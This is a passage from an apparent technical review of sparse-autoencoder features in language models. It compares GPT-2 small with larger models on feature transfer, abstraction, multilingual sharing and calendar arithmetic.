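To find out which GPT-2 small features recur in GPT-2 medium, Chen and colleagues first sorted the features into two groups. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it fired on every version, as a feature for the last comma in a list would. They called all other features semantic, including any for food or animals.

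They then measured whether each feature contributed to predictions in the same way in both models. For each token, they multiplied the feature's value by its direct effect on the score of the word that came next, then correlated these products between the original and the transferred feature. Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features varied more, with some transferring very well and others hardly at all.

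Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep similar dimensions for sentence structure and use many of their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. Their results fit this idea, but they didn't test it directly. The semantic group contains every feature that fails the structural test, so it may include noisy features with no clear meaning.

In GPT-2, features for phrases and grammatical roles recur more reliably between SAE training runs, and structural features also transfer more reliably between models. Some of the features that fail to transfer may therefore be ones that another SAE on GPT-2 small wouldn't have learned either.

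A few features with known functions also kept their roles. Two features in GPT-2 small that affect the model's confidence still had large values in GPT-2 medium and still wrote mostly to directions with little effect on the choice of next token. Another feature, which reduces a head's attention to the first token, did the same for a head in GPT-2 medium. But it also increased attention to that token in a different head, so a transferred feature can gain new effects.

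Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors between models, and their success also varied with the concept. They computed the vectors from average activations, without an SAE. In Gemma 2 9B, a vector from the 2B model made 83 per cent of answers German, compared with 85 per cent for the 9B model's own vector. For Greek, the figures were 4 and 87 per cent. Languages common in web text tended to transfer better.

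### How much of a GPT-2 dictionary to expect

None of these experiments compares GPT-2 small with Gemma, Llama or Qwen, because their methods require a shared tokenizer. They also don't report how often features recur between models and between training runs under the same rule. With both rates, one could calculate

$$\text{relative recurrence}=\frac{\text{share that recurs in the other model}}{\text{share that recurs in a second run on the same model}}$$

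If 30 per cent of GPT-2's features recur in a larger model and 40 per cent recur in a second run on GPT-2, the relative recurrence is 75 per cent. Without the second run as a baseline, one might wrongly conclude that the larger model lacks 70 per cent of GPT-2's features.

In a TopK dictionary like that of Gerasimov and colleagues, roughly half of the features are stable, and these are the best candidates for recurring in a larger model. They include many features for phrases, grammatical roles and common topics. About a tenth are unstable and hardly ever recur even in GPT-2, so there is little reason to expect individual matches for them in a larger model. Whether the rest recur will probably depend on the larger model's SAE as much as on the model itself. These proportions are only a rough guide, since a feature can be stable because of something specific to GPT-2, such as its tokenizer.

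The share of GPT-2 features that recur in a larger model could exceed Llama's sharing rate of 30 per cent. A GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features covers mainly common concepts, which a larger model's SAE is more likely to learn than the rare concepts that fill much of a wider dictionary. The larger model's SAE may also split common concepts into narrower features, which a one-to-one match would miss.

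A single failed match is therefore weak evidence that a larger model lacks a feature. If each training run has an even chance of learning the feature, five independently trained dictionaries will all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. Public releases rarely allow a comparison across several independent dictionaries. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope used the same random seed.

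## From surface form to meaning

Researchers often describe features in larger language models as more abstract than those in GPT-2. Feature descriptions are a poor way to check this, because a feature that fires on the word "hereby" can get the description "legal reasoning". A proper test compares texts chosen so that meaning and wording vary independently.

### What makes a feature abstract

A feature is abstract to the extent that it fires on the same content in different wordings, formats or media, and not on similar surface forms with different content. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) gives a pair of sentences that tests both conditions for backtracking, which means giving up one approach and trying another. An abstract backtracking feature would fire on "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which doesn't contain the word "wait", but not on "Please wait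 by the entrance".

Let r₊ be the share of reworded texts on which a feature fires, and r₋ the share of controls with similar wording on which it stays silent. Their harmonic mean is high only if both are high:

$$A=\frac{2\,r_+\,r_-}{r_+ + r_-}$$

Suppose half of the backtracking texts and all of the controls contain "wait". A feature that fires on that word has r₊ = 0.5 and r₋ = 0, so A = 0. A feature that fires on 80 per cent of the backtracking texts and 10 per cent of the controls has r₊ = 0.8 and r₋ = 0.9, so A ≈ 0.85.

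Abstraction is different from generality, which is how much content a feature covers. A feature for one particular bridge can be abstract despite being narrow, while a feature for all punctuation marks covers more content but is tied to form. Abstraction also doesn't always increase with depth in the network. Layers near the output have to predict a specific next token, so their features can be about form again, like the late Gemma features that promote words starting with a particular letter. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet partly because they expected abstract features there.

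### One-layer models and GPT-2 small

The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied has hundreds of features for the word "the", including separate ones for physics and mathematics texts. These token-in-context features are only partly abstract because, although they depend on the subject of the text, which can be worded in many ways, they activate only on one particular token.

This is partly because the model has only one layer, so the MLP's output goes almost directly into the scores for the next token. A feature for "the" in biology texts is useful because it can raise the scores of biology nouns, and no later layer can combine a general biology feature with the word "the".

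GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and SAEs on its attention outputs show what each token receives from other tokens. Three families of features stand out, all of which also occur in a two-layer model:

- Induction features predict that a token will follow the same word as before. After "A B … A", such a feature promotes B.
- Local-context features depend on a nearby phrase or construction.
- High-level-context features depend on the subject of a longer passage.

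Induction features can be general without being abstract. One in layer 5 predicts a hyphen when a token that was followed by a hyphen earlier appears again, whatever the text is about. It responds to a pattern of repeated tokens, which rewording the text would break. In layer 6, 158 features depended mainly on a single attention head known for induction, and 117 of them predicted the repeated token in at least 60 per cent of test cases.

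GPT-2 small also has feature families that did not appear in the two-layer model. Successor features continue a sequence such as "15, 16" with "17", name-mover features predict a name that appeared earlier, and others suppress a repeated word. These features perform more varied operations, but most still act on particular tokens.

The high-level-context features are the most likely to represent abstract meaning. However, the family labels come mainly from looking at where features fire, often for only the first 30 features in a layer. A feature that fires throughout a passage about medicine might be responding to the subject or just to its usual vocabulary, and the only way to find out which is to reword the passage.

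### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in their 34M-feature sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fires on descriptions of the bridge in several other languages and on images of it, although they trained the autoencoder only on text. An image shares no wording with a sentence, so this feature can't just detect particular tokens.

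To test how specific the Golden Gate Bridge feature is, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the text is irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations matched the bridge well, while weaker ones also occurred on text about other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its maximum value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

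*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature's name fits only its strongest activations, which the author estimates by eye to be less than 10 per cent of all its activations. By Anthropic's ratings, the text at a typical activation is irrelevant to the bridge. One reply suggests weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose a feature fires 90 times at a value of 1 and ten times at a value of 50. The ten strong activations are 10 per cent of the activations but 500 / 590, or about 85 per cent, of the total strength.

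Weighting makes sense for judging what a feature does in the model, since strong activations change the residual stream most. It doesn't help someone who wants to use the feature as a detector, because a threshold high enough to exclude unrelated cases may also miss real ones. The evidence for abstraction therefore applies mainly to strong activations. A stricter control would also include text that uses the same words for something else, such as the strait that the bridge crosses.

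### The code-error feature

Tests of a code-error feature in the 1M dictionary come closer to the full definition. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a Python function in which the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt". The feature fired on the mistake, and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme. It did not fire when the same misspelling appeared in English directions for a walk, where it was not a programming error.

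The feature also responds to errors without a misspelling, such as dividing by zero, adding a string to a number, and passing −1 as the number of times to repeat a message. Very different pieces of code activate it because each contains an error. Templeton and colleagues don't claim that the feature covers every kind of programming error, and they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds.

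Steering the feature also changes Sonnet's output. Setting it to three times its maximum made Sonnet produce an error message for correct code. At −5 times its maximum, Sonnet gave the result the faulty code would have produced without the bug. When the prompt ended with an extra marker for a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the function correctly, though this depended on the exact prompt.

These cases show that a large model's dictionary can contain abstract features, but not how common such features are. Templeton and colleagues chose the Golden Gate feature because it was easy to interpret, and they found the code-error feature by searching for features active in programming contexts. By their frequency rule, a GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 features would be too small to include a feature for one bridge, even if GPT-2 represents that bridge.

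### GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B on matched texts

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B by running both on 688 short texts in seven categories. Most texts came in three versions, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight".

For each version of a category, the author selected five specialist features, which fire on texts of that kind but rarely on texts from other categories. If specialists follow meaning, different versions of the same content should have the same specialists. Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two lists as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both. Two lists of five with one feature in common have a similarity of 1/9, or 0.11.

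The study also compared the 20 most active features, whether or not they were specialists, and the cosine similarity between whole lists of feature values. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist overlap (Jaccard) | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| Pairs of versions with no shared specialist | 6 of 19 | 7 of 19 |
| Overlap in the 20 most active features | 18.9% | 60.3% |
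| Features active on a text | about 1% | about 7 to 38% |
| Cosine similarity, same topic | 0.503 | 0.825 |
| Cosine similarity, different topics | 0.137 | 0.695 |

Specialists in both models mostly follow surface form, and the difference between 0.151 and 0.181 is too small to mean much. Over 19 pairs it adds up to 0.57, and two pairs with three shared specialists instead of one would be enough to produce that. The selection also uses the same cut-off for both models, counting a feature as active if its value is at least 5.0. Feature values depend on the scale of a model's activations, so this cut-off can be strict in one model and lenient in the other.

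The overlap among the most active features may be weaker evidence than it seems that Gemma represents different wordings of the same content similarly, because even texts on different topics have a similarity of 0.695 in Gemma. The author attributes the overlap to Gemma's "denser" representation, meaning that more of its features are active on any given text, but the number of active features depends partly on the SAE.

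### Whether SAE settings could explain the result

A constant background could produce Gemma's high similarities without any extra abstraction. Imagine scaling each GPT-2 list of feature values to length 1, then adding the same perpendicular component, with squared length s, to all of them. A cosine similarity of c then becomes

$$c'=\frac{c+s}{1+s}$$

With s = 1.83, GPT-2's similarity between different topics rises from 0.137 to 0.695, the same as Gemma's. Its same-topic similarity rises from 0.503 to 0.824, almost exactly Gemma's 0.825. By these figures, Gemma separates topics no better than GPT-2 after allowing for features that fire on everything. In the post's second set of averages, same-topic and different-topic similarities are 0.53 and 0.14 for GPT-2 and 0.93 and 0.80 for Gemma. The match is looser there, since the background predicts a same-topic similarity of 0.89 for Gemma, below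 the reported 0.93.

SAE settings could easily produce such a background. The author's choice among Gemma Scope's sparsity levels affects how many features are active. If Gemma's dense features are among the 20 most active in every text, they raise the overlap regardless of what the texts mean.

The start-of-text token could have an even larger effect. Gemma Scope's training excluded this token and its massive activation, so thousands of features might exceed their thresholds on it. If the dictionaries have 16,384 features, 38 per cent is about 6,200, which is hard to reach with ordinary tokens in a short sentence. Repeating the analysis without the start-of-text token, and at several sparsity levels, would show how much of the 60.3 per cent remains. Measuring the top-20 overlap between different topics would show whether the shared features relate to content.

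Layer choice probably explains less of the density, because the tested layers are at broadly similar relative depths in the two models (6, 8, 10 and 11 in GPT-2, and 23, 30, 37 and 41 in Gemma). It matters more for the finding that texts cluster by topic in all the tested GPT-2 layers but only in the last Gemma layer. The GPT-2 dictionaries are trained on the residual stream as it enters a layer, and the Gemma dictionaries on the stream as it leaves. The last Gemma dictionary therefore covers the output of all 42 layers, while the last GPT-2 dictionary stops one layer short.

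This is one informal study, and its texts test only half of the definition of abstraction. They vary the wording while keeping the content the same, but there are no controls with the same wording and different content. The results give no good reason to think that Gemma's features are more abstract than GPT-2's, but they don't rule it out.

### Training SAEs to look beyond one token

Standard SAEs may favour surface features in language models of any size. They reconstruct each token's activation separately, so features for the current word reduce the error, just as features for the topic do. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that this training objective causes SAEs to miss meaning that the language model represents. To test this, they trained a different kind of SAE on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

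Their method reserves 20 per cent of the dictionary for high-level features, which should change slowly as the text continues. Let z be the list of high-level feature values on a token, z′ the list on the token before it, and s the cosine similarity. For a batch of pairs from different texts, the main part of the extra loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,\,z'_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_i,\,z'_j)}}$$

The loss is low when a token resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles tokens from other texts. In a batch of two, similarities of 0.9 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the token from the other text give a loss of 0.37, while equal similarities give 0.69. Constant features would not lower the loss, because they would make all texts look alike.

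Bhalla and colleagues used probes on the features to predict an exam question's subject, which question it was, and each word's part of speech. In both Pythia and Gemma, the temporal SAEs did clearly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on subject and question, with little or no loss on part of speech. Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 small, so a lack of topic features in a standard GPT-2 dictionary could come from how the SAE was trained rather than from the model's size.

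*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found traces of topic even in standard SAEs for the same two models. After a feature fired, later activations still pointed partly in its direction. This effect faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents. The signal therefore depends partly on the document being continuous, but a standard SAE has no way to carry it from one token to the next.

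Their persistent SAE adds a memory to each feature. If a is a feature's new value on token t, its remembered value h is

$$h_t=\lambda h_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)a_t$$

Training sets a separate λ for each feature. With λ = 0.5, a feature loses half of its remembered value after one token, while with λ = 0.99 this takes about 69 tokens. Most features were fast, often responding to letters, word fragments or grammatical patterns. A small group of slow features tracked broader subjects. Features chosen by λ alone predicted the current subject of a text nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels.

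Slow features had lower automated explanation scores than fast ones, at 0.84 compared with 0.93 in Pythia and 0.79 compared with 0.89 in Gemma. The usual test of interpretability therefore gives higher scores to features that depend on the current token. A model with more abstract features could score worse on it, which is another reason not to use explanation scores to measure abstraction.

A feature can persist without representing anything abstract. For example, it can remain active through a legal document because legal vocabulary keeps recurring. Both methods also build in some of the persistence they measure, so smooth feature values alone are weak evidence of abstraction. The subject probes are better evidence, but texts on the same subject also tend to use the same words.

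Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether features capture meaning. They trained SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, using activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. A Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average for the chunk it is given, while a Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average for a neighbouring chunk of the same document. The neighbour often covers the same subject in different words, so training an SAE to predict it favours information that doesn't depend on exact wording.

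They then sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary and examined ten texts on which each feature fired strongly. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain them. By this test, 17.2 per cent of features in a standard BatchTopK dictionary were high-level, compared with 34.8 per cent in the Mean-Chunk dictionary. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait", the Mean-Chunk SAE still detected 66 per cent of backtracking cases, while the token-level SAEs detected less than 5 per cent.

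The Cross-Chunk SAE did best at finding another passage from the same document when the two shared few words. The correct passage was among its top five results 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for a temporal SAE. However, the features of chunk-level SAEs describe a whole passage, so they can't show which token matters. These SAEs also use about 128 active features for an entire chunk, whereas a token-level SAE uses that many for every token. Part of their advantage may therefore come from having fewer active features to encode detail.

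A standard recipe can produce abstract features, such as the Golden Gate and code-error features found with ordinary token-level SAEs, but it seems to make them rarer. The 17.2 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B is the most useful measure of how rare they are. Wang and colleagues tested only one language model, so that figure can't show whether model size has an effect. Running the same test on GPT-2 small, with a BatchTopK dictionary trained the same way, would give a direct comparison.

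## Features shared across languages

Translated sentences are a demanding test of whether a feature is abstract, because translation replaces nearly every word but keeps the meaning. Comparisons with GPT-2 are difficult on this test because OpenAI removed non-English pages from its training text. A lack of multilingual features in GPT-2 may therefore have nothing to do with its size.

### Telling three kinds of feature apart

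A feature that fires on a French sentence about bread could detect French, bread in French text only, or bread in any language. Researchers can distinguish these by testing the feature on the sentence and its translation, and on a second translated pair about an unrelated subject as a control.

| Kind of feature | French, about bread | English translation | French, unrelated | English, unrelated |
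|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for French | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| Bread, in French only | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| Bread, in any language | fires | fires | silent | silent |

Real features rarely fit a row exactly, so each cell should be a firing rate over many sentences. Testing more languages also helps, because a feature that fires on mentions of bread in French and English may not fire on them in Chinese.

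To measure sharing across a whole dictionary, let A be the set of features that fire anywhere in a text, and B the set that fire anywhere in its translation. Their overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If a text and its translation each activate 100 features and share 40 of them, the overlap is 40/160 = 0.25. Some features fire on almost any text, so the overlap between unrelated texts in the same two languages is needed as a baseline. If those texts also activate 100 features each but share 20, the baseline is 20/180 = 0.11, and only the remaining 0.14 comes from shared meaning.

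The baseline doesn't correct for names and numbers, which often stay the same in translation, so a feature for "1789" counts as shared although it depends on particular tokens. It also doesn't correct for token splitting, which lowers the overlap. If the French version activates the same 100 features as the English one plus 50 for word fragments, the overlap is only 0.67.

### What GPT-2 could learn from its training text

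OpenAI's filter left about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of WebText, as measured by a language detector, or 250 parts per million. Templeton and colleagues' rule gives a threshold of 41 per million for Bloom's dictionaries, so a feature for French text in general is plausible if OpenWebText contains as much French. But a word that makes up one in 1,000 French tokens would make up only 0.25 per million of all tokens, which is far too rare for a feature of its own.

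*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) notes that every feature in Bloom's dictionaries has an automatic label on Neuronpedia, so anyone can search the labels for French, German or Spanish. A label that mentions French could also belong to a feature for articles about France or for borrowed words such as "café", so features found this way would still need the test with translated sentences. There seems to be no published count of GPT-2 features that pass it.

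Gao and colleagues make one direct but informal comparison between GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The GPT-2 small features they found interesting respond to patterns such as nested quotation marks or an unexpected break in a repeated sequence. In GPT-4 they tended to find more complex features, including some that fire on the same concept in several languages. They came across these examples during other work, and GPT-4 differs from GPT-2 small in its training text and autoencoder dictionary as well as its size.

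The larger open models had more opportunity than GPT-2 to learn other languages, because they usually saw far more non-English text, even when its share of the training data was small. The training texts of Pythia and Gemma 2 are mostly English, but Pythia's includes proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) puts the multilingual share of Llama 3's training data at about 3 per cent, which would be about 450 billion tokens, more than Pythia's entire training run. Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages.

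The text used to train an SAE also affects which languages its features cover. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs were trained on mostly English text, so they could miss a French feature that GPT-2 has. Qwen-Scope's SAEs were trained on Qwen's own pretraining text, so they are more likely to cover the languages those models handle.

### Features that detect a language

To find language detectors, Deng and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 100 sentences in ten languages. They scored each feature s for each language L by

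$$\nu_s^L=\mu_s^L-\gamma_s^L$$

where μ is the feature's average value in that language and γ is its average over the other nine. For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest, and sometimes a second one did too. The pattern was similar in all three models, so it gives no sign that detectors depend on size within this range.

The score favours strong features over exclusive ones. A feature that averages 10 in French, 9 in Spanish and 0 elsewhere scores 10 − 9/9 = 9 for French, while one that averages 5 in French and 0 elsewhere scores 5. This could explain why, in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish. Such a feature may respond to something the two languages have in common.

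Language detectors also depend on context. Deng and colleagues placed French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences and found that, compared with when the nouns stood alone, the Spanish features were more active on them and the French or Korean features were less active. Both effects were larger for French nouns than for Korean ones, and larger in deeper layers.

Attention probably carries this information from the earlier words. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) decomposes the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B to see which parts of the network write in the direction of its French and Spanish features. At layer 23, attention heads in the same layer contribute most. At layer 29, layer 23 and earlier MLPs also contribute.

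Removing the directions of a language's top two features worsened the model's predictions much more in that language than in others. In some layers, removing both French directions together worsened French predictions by more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. However, the method subtracts everything in the activation that lies along a feature's direction, even on tokens where the feature doesn't fire. It can therefore also remove content from other features that point partly the same way, which can contribute to the measured effect.

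### Unwanted switching between languages

Multilingual models occasionally switch to a language the user did not request. *Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. A feature for Chinese was highly active on the answer, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text.

The Qwen Team looked at many such cases in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. The encoder value of the Chinese feature rose over several tokens before the first Chinese token and peaked at the switch. When the researchers subtracted the feature's direction from the last layer just before the switch, the models switched less often. Subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

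They also built this suppression into fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. For text in any language j other than the unwanted one, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\sum_{s}\text{ReLU}\big(f_s(x)-\alpha_j\big)$$

Here f_s(x) is the encoder value of a feature s for the unwanted language, before TopK selects the active features. α_j is that feature's average on text in language j, which can be negative. If the average is −2 and the value rises to 1, the penalty is 3, whereas measured from zero it would be 1. The extra loss therefore penalizes a rising value before the feature would count as strongly active.

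The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to each language after fine-tuning on 210,000 examples.

| Switch to | Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | Qwen3-1.7B, with penalty | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Russian | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Korean | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The penalty reduced language switching in every case, but by different amounts. With 110,000 examples, it cut switching to Chinese from 0.68 to 0.31 per cent in the smaller model, but only from 0.83 to 0.62 per cent in the 8B model, where two baseline methods did nearly as well, at 0.70 per cent. After training against Chinese, scores on general benchmarks changed by between −2.9 and +2.4 points, so the claim that the method preserves other abilities is only approximately true.

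These experiments give good evidence that language detectors help determine the language of the output. They don't show whether the models use the same features for the same meaning in different languages.

### Concepts shared between languages

The best-known evidence that larger models share more features between languages comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which reports that the production model Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature helps predict the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

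The researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese. For each layer and pair of languages, they computed the overlap J between a paragraph and its translation and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features near the start and end of the models were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Haiku shared more features across languages than the smaller model did. The difference was especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, where shared spelling can't easily explain it because the two languages use different writing systems.

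The researchers also tested the role of shared features by asking Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features found on an English prompt, Haiku gave a suitable synonym in each language. The replacement needed six times the features' normal strength, so it shows what the features can do more clearly than how much they usually contribute.

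Features that represent the same concept across languages can still favour English in the output. The shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalents, which depended more on additional language-specific features.

The comparison doesn't isolate model size. Anthropic doesn't identify the smaller model or say how much non-English text either model was trained on. Each model has its own transcoder, and a difference in quality or width between the transcoders could change the overlap.

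In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared two models of the same size with very different training text. More than 90 per cent of the text for Llama 3 8B was English, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of each model. For grammatical concepts such as gender, number and tense, they trained a separate linear probe in each language and found the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

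The overlap of these features between languages, measured by the same formula, was as high as 0.5. For two sets of 32, this means that about 21 features appear in both, since 21/(64 − 21) ≈ 0.49. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Overlap was broadly similar in Llama and Aya, with a few exceptions such as negative polarity.

Ablation confirmed that the probes rely on shared features. Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, which reduced the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61 per cent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64 per cent, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. Changing a single feature often altered the tense, number or gender of a translation, though it failed for some concepts and sometimes produced nonsense.

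The similarity between Llama and Aya could come partly from the SAEs. Brinkmann and colleagues trained both SAEs on 250 million tokens of The Pile. An SAE trained on little Turkish is less likely to learn a feature for Turkish plurals, even if the model represents them separately, and may reconstruct them with a feature for English plurals instead. The researchers checked that the SAEs also reconstruct other languages well, but that doesn't rule out this kind of substitution.

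Qwen-Scope holds the training text constant and varies model size. For each of 13 languages, the Qwen Team ranked features by how much more often they fired on toxic messages than on clean ones. They compared the top ten features across languages, separately in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and between European languages, and it was somewhat higher and more stable in the 8B model.

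Features chosen on English messages also detected toxicity in other languages. A message counted as toxic if any of the chosen features fired on it. This worked well for Russian and French, less well for Arabic and Chinese, and worst for Amharic. The larger model did better overall. Because the two models have closely matched dictionaries, this is the best evidence for an effect of size in open models, but the improvement is modest and the comparison covers only one concept and one pair of models.

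### Model size or training text

Training a model of similar size on multilingual text can test whether GPT-2 small is too small to learn shared features. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the English share from 90 to 20 per cent and split the rest equally between the other languages. All the models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language.

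They measured how evenly a feature fires across the languages. If p_l is the share of its active text samples that are in language l, the score is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l\ln p_l$$

A feature that fires in only one language scores 0, one that fires equally in two scores 0.43, and one that fires equally in all five scores 1. In every mixture, the average score was low in early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. A model trained only on the four non-English languages, in equal amounts, showed the same pattern. Shared features therefore don't require a dominant language, and a 12-layer model is large enough to learn them.

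An even score doesn't prove shared meaning, because a feature for full stops also fires in many languages. Harrasse and colleagues found some evidence of shared meaning when they traced how the models complete equivalent sentences, such as a list of the seasons, and saw groups of multilingual features in the middle layers. A four-layer model didn't show the rise and fall across layers. They interpret this as a sign that models need a minimum size, but that model was also trained on simple children's stories instead of web text.

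The training mixture still had some effect, since the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77 to 84 per cent when the English share grew. Even in the mixture that was 90 per cent English, each of the other languages made up 2.5 per cent of the text, about 100 times the share of French in WebText. The experiment shows that GPT-2's size was probably not the obstacle to shared features, but it does not show how little text in another language would have been enough.

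If GPT-2 does lack shared features, its training text is therefore the more likely reason. Judging by Llama and Aya, the proportion of non-English text seems to matter less once a model has seen a substantial amount of several languages. Greater size may then increase how many features the languages share, which would fit both the Qwen3 results and the comparison with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Separating the effect of model size from that of the training text would take a grid of models with 180 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained at each size with non-English shares of 0.03, 1, 10 and 50 per cent. All would need the same number of training tokens, the same tokenizer and the same SAE recipe, and the SAEs should be trained on equal amounts of each language. Comparing J, relative to its unrelated-text baseline, across sizes at a fixed share would show the effect of size, and comparing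 it across shares at a fixed size would show the effect of the text. A few extra runs with more total tokens but the same number of non-English tokens would show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. Harrasse and colleagues have released models that cover part of the smallest size, but not the very low shares, where GPT-2 belongs, or the larger sizes.

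## Code, arithmetic and multi-step reasoning features

A language model can represent a concept clearly without being able to calculate with it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small has features that place the days of the week in order around a circle. Yet GPT-2 does no better than chance on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

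### Calendar circles

A circle has two dimensions, so a single feature direction can't describe it. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for groups of features with similar directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. They used Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries and trained their own for Mistral 7B, an open model with more than 50 times as many parameters. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, separate groups of features form circles for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months.

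To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They combined each day with delays of 1 to 7 days, and each month with delays of 1 to 12 months. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
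| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

A model could answer these questions by rotating around the circle. Each day takes up 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4. If Monday is at 0 degrees, two days later is at about 102.9 degrees, which is Wednesday.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the larger models use the circle to identify the starting day. They moved the activation for one day to another day's point on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average. If Monday moves to Friday's point at 205.7 degrees, the answer should change from Wednesday to Sunday, at 308.6 degrees. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

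The circle found through SAE features also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it put the new answer's score 2.01 above the original answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. Two layers earlier, the SAE circle still gave a difference of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. The SAE features therefore capture information that Mistral uses. GPT-2 has no equivalent test because it can't do the task.

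### Adding months as ordinary numbers

A model may do calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than rotation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The sum forms at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18. The circular arrangement of the answer doesn't appear reliably at that token until layers 22 to 25.

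The main evidence comes from copying part of an activation from one prompt to another. When Feucht and colleagues copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, this produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, made the model output 14 or 114. Over 60 per cent of these interventions gave the predicted sum or the sum plus 100, and none gave a month.

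This is compatible with the experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which changed the starting day but didn't test how the models add the delay. A calendar circle can identify the starting day or month while the calculation happens elsewhere. GPT-2 may therefore lack the addition step, the conversion from a sum to a day, or both. The conversion is difficult even for Llama. When it answered months questions wrongly, such as 20 months after October, copying showed that it had still computed the right sum in 63 per cent of interventions.

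The accuracy table is weaker evidence about model size than it looks, because accuracy seems to depend heavily on how the question is worded. With Engels's prompts, Llama 3 8B got 59 per cent of the weekday questions and 99 per cent of the months questions right. With Feucht's prompts, Llama 3.1 8B got 92 per cent on weekdays and 82 per cent on months. The slight difference between the two Llama versions is unlikely to explain why months became harder than weekdays. GPT-2 was tested with only one wording per task.

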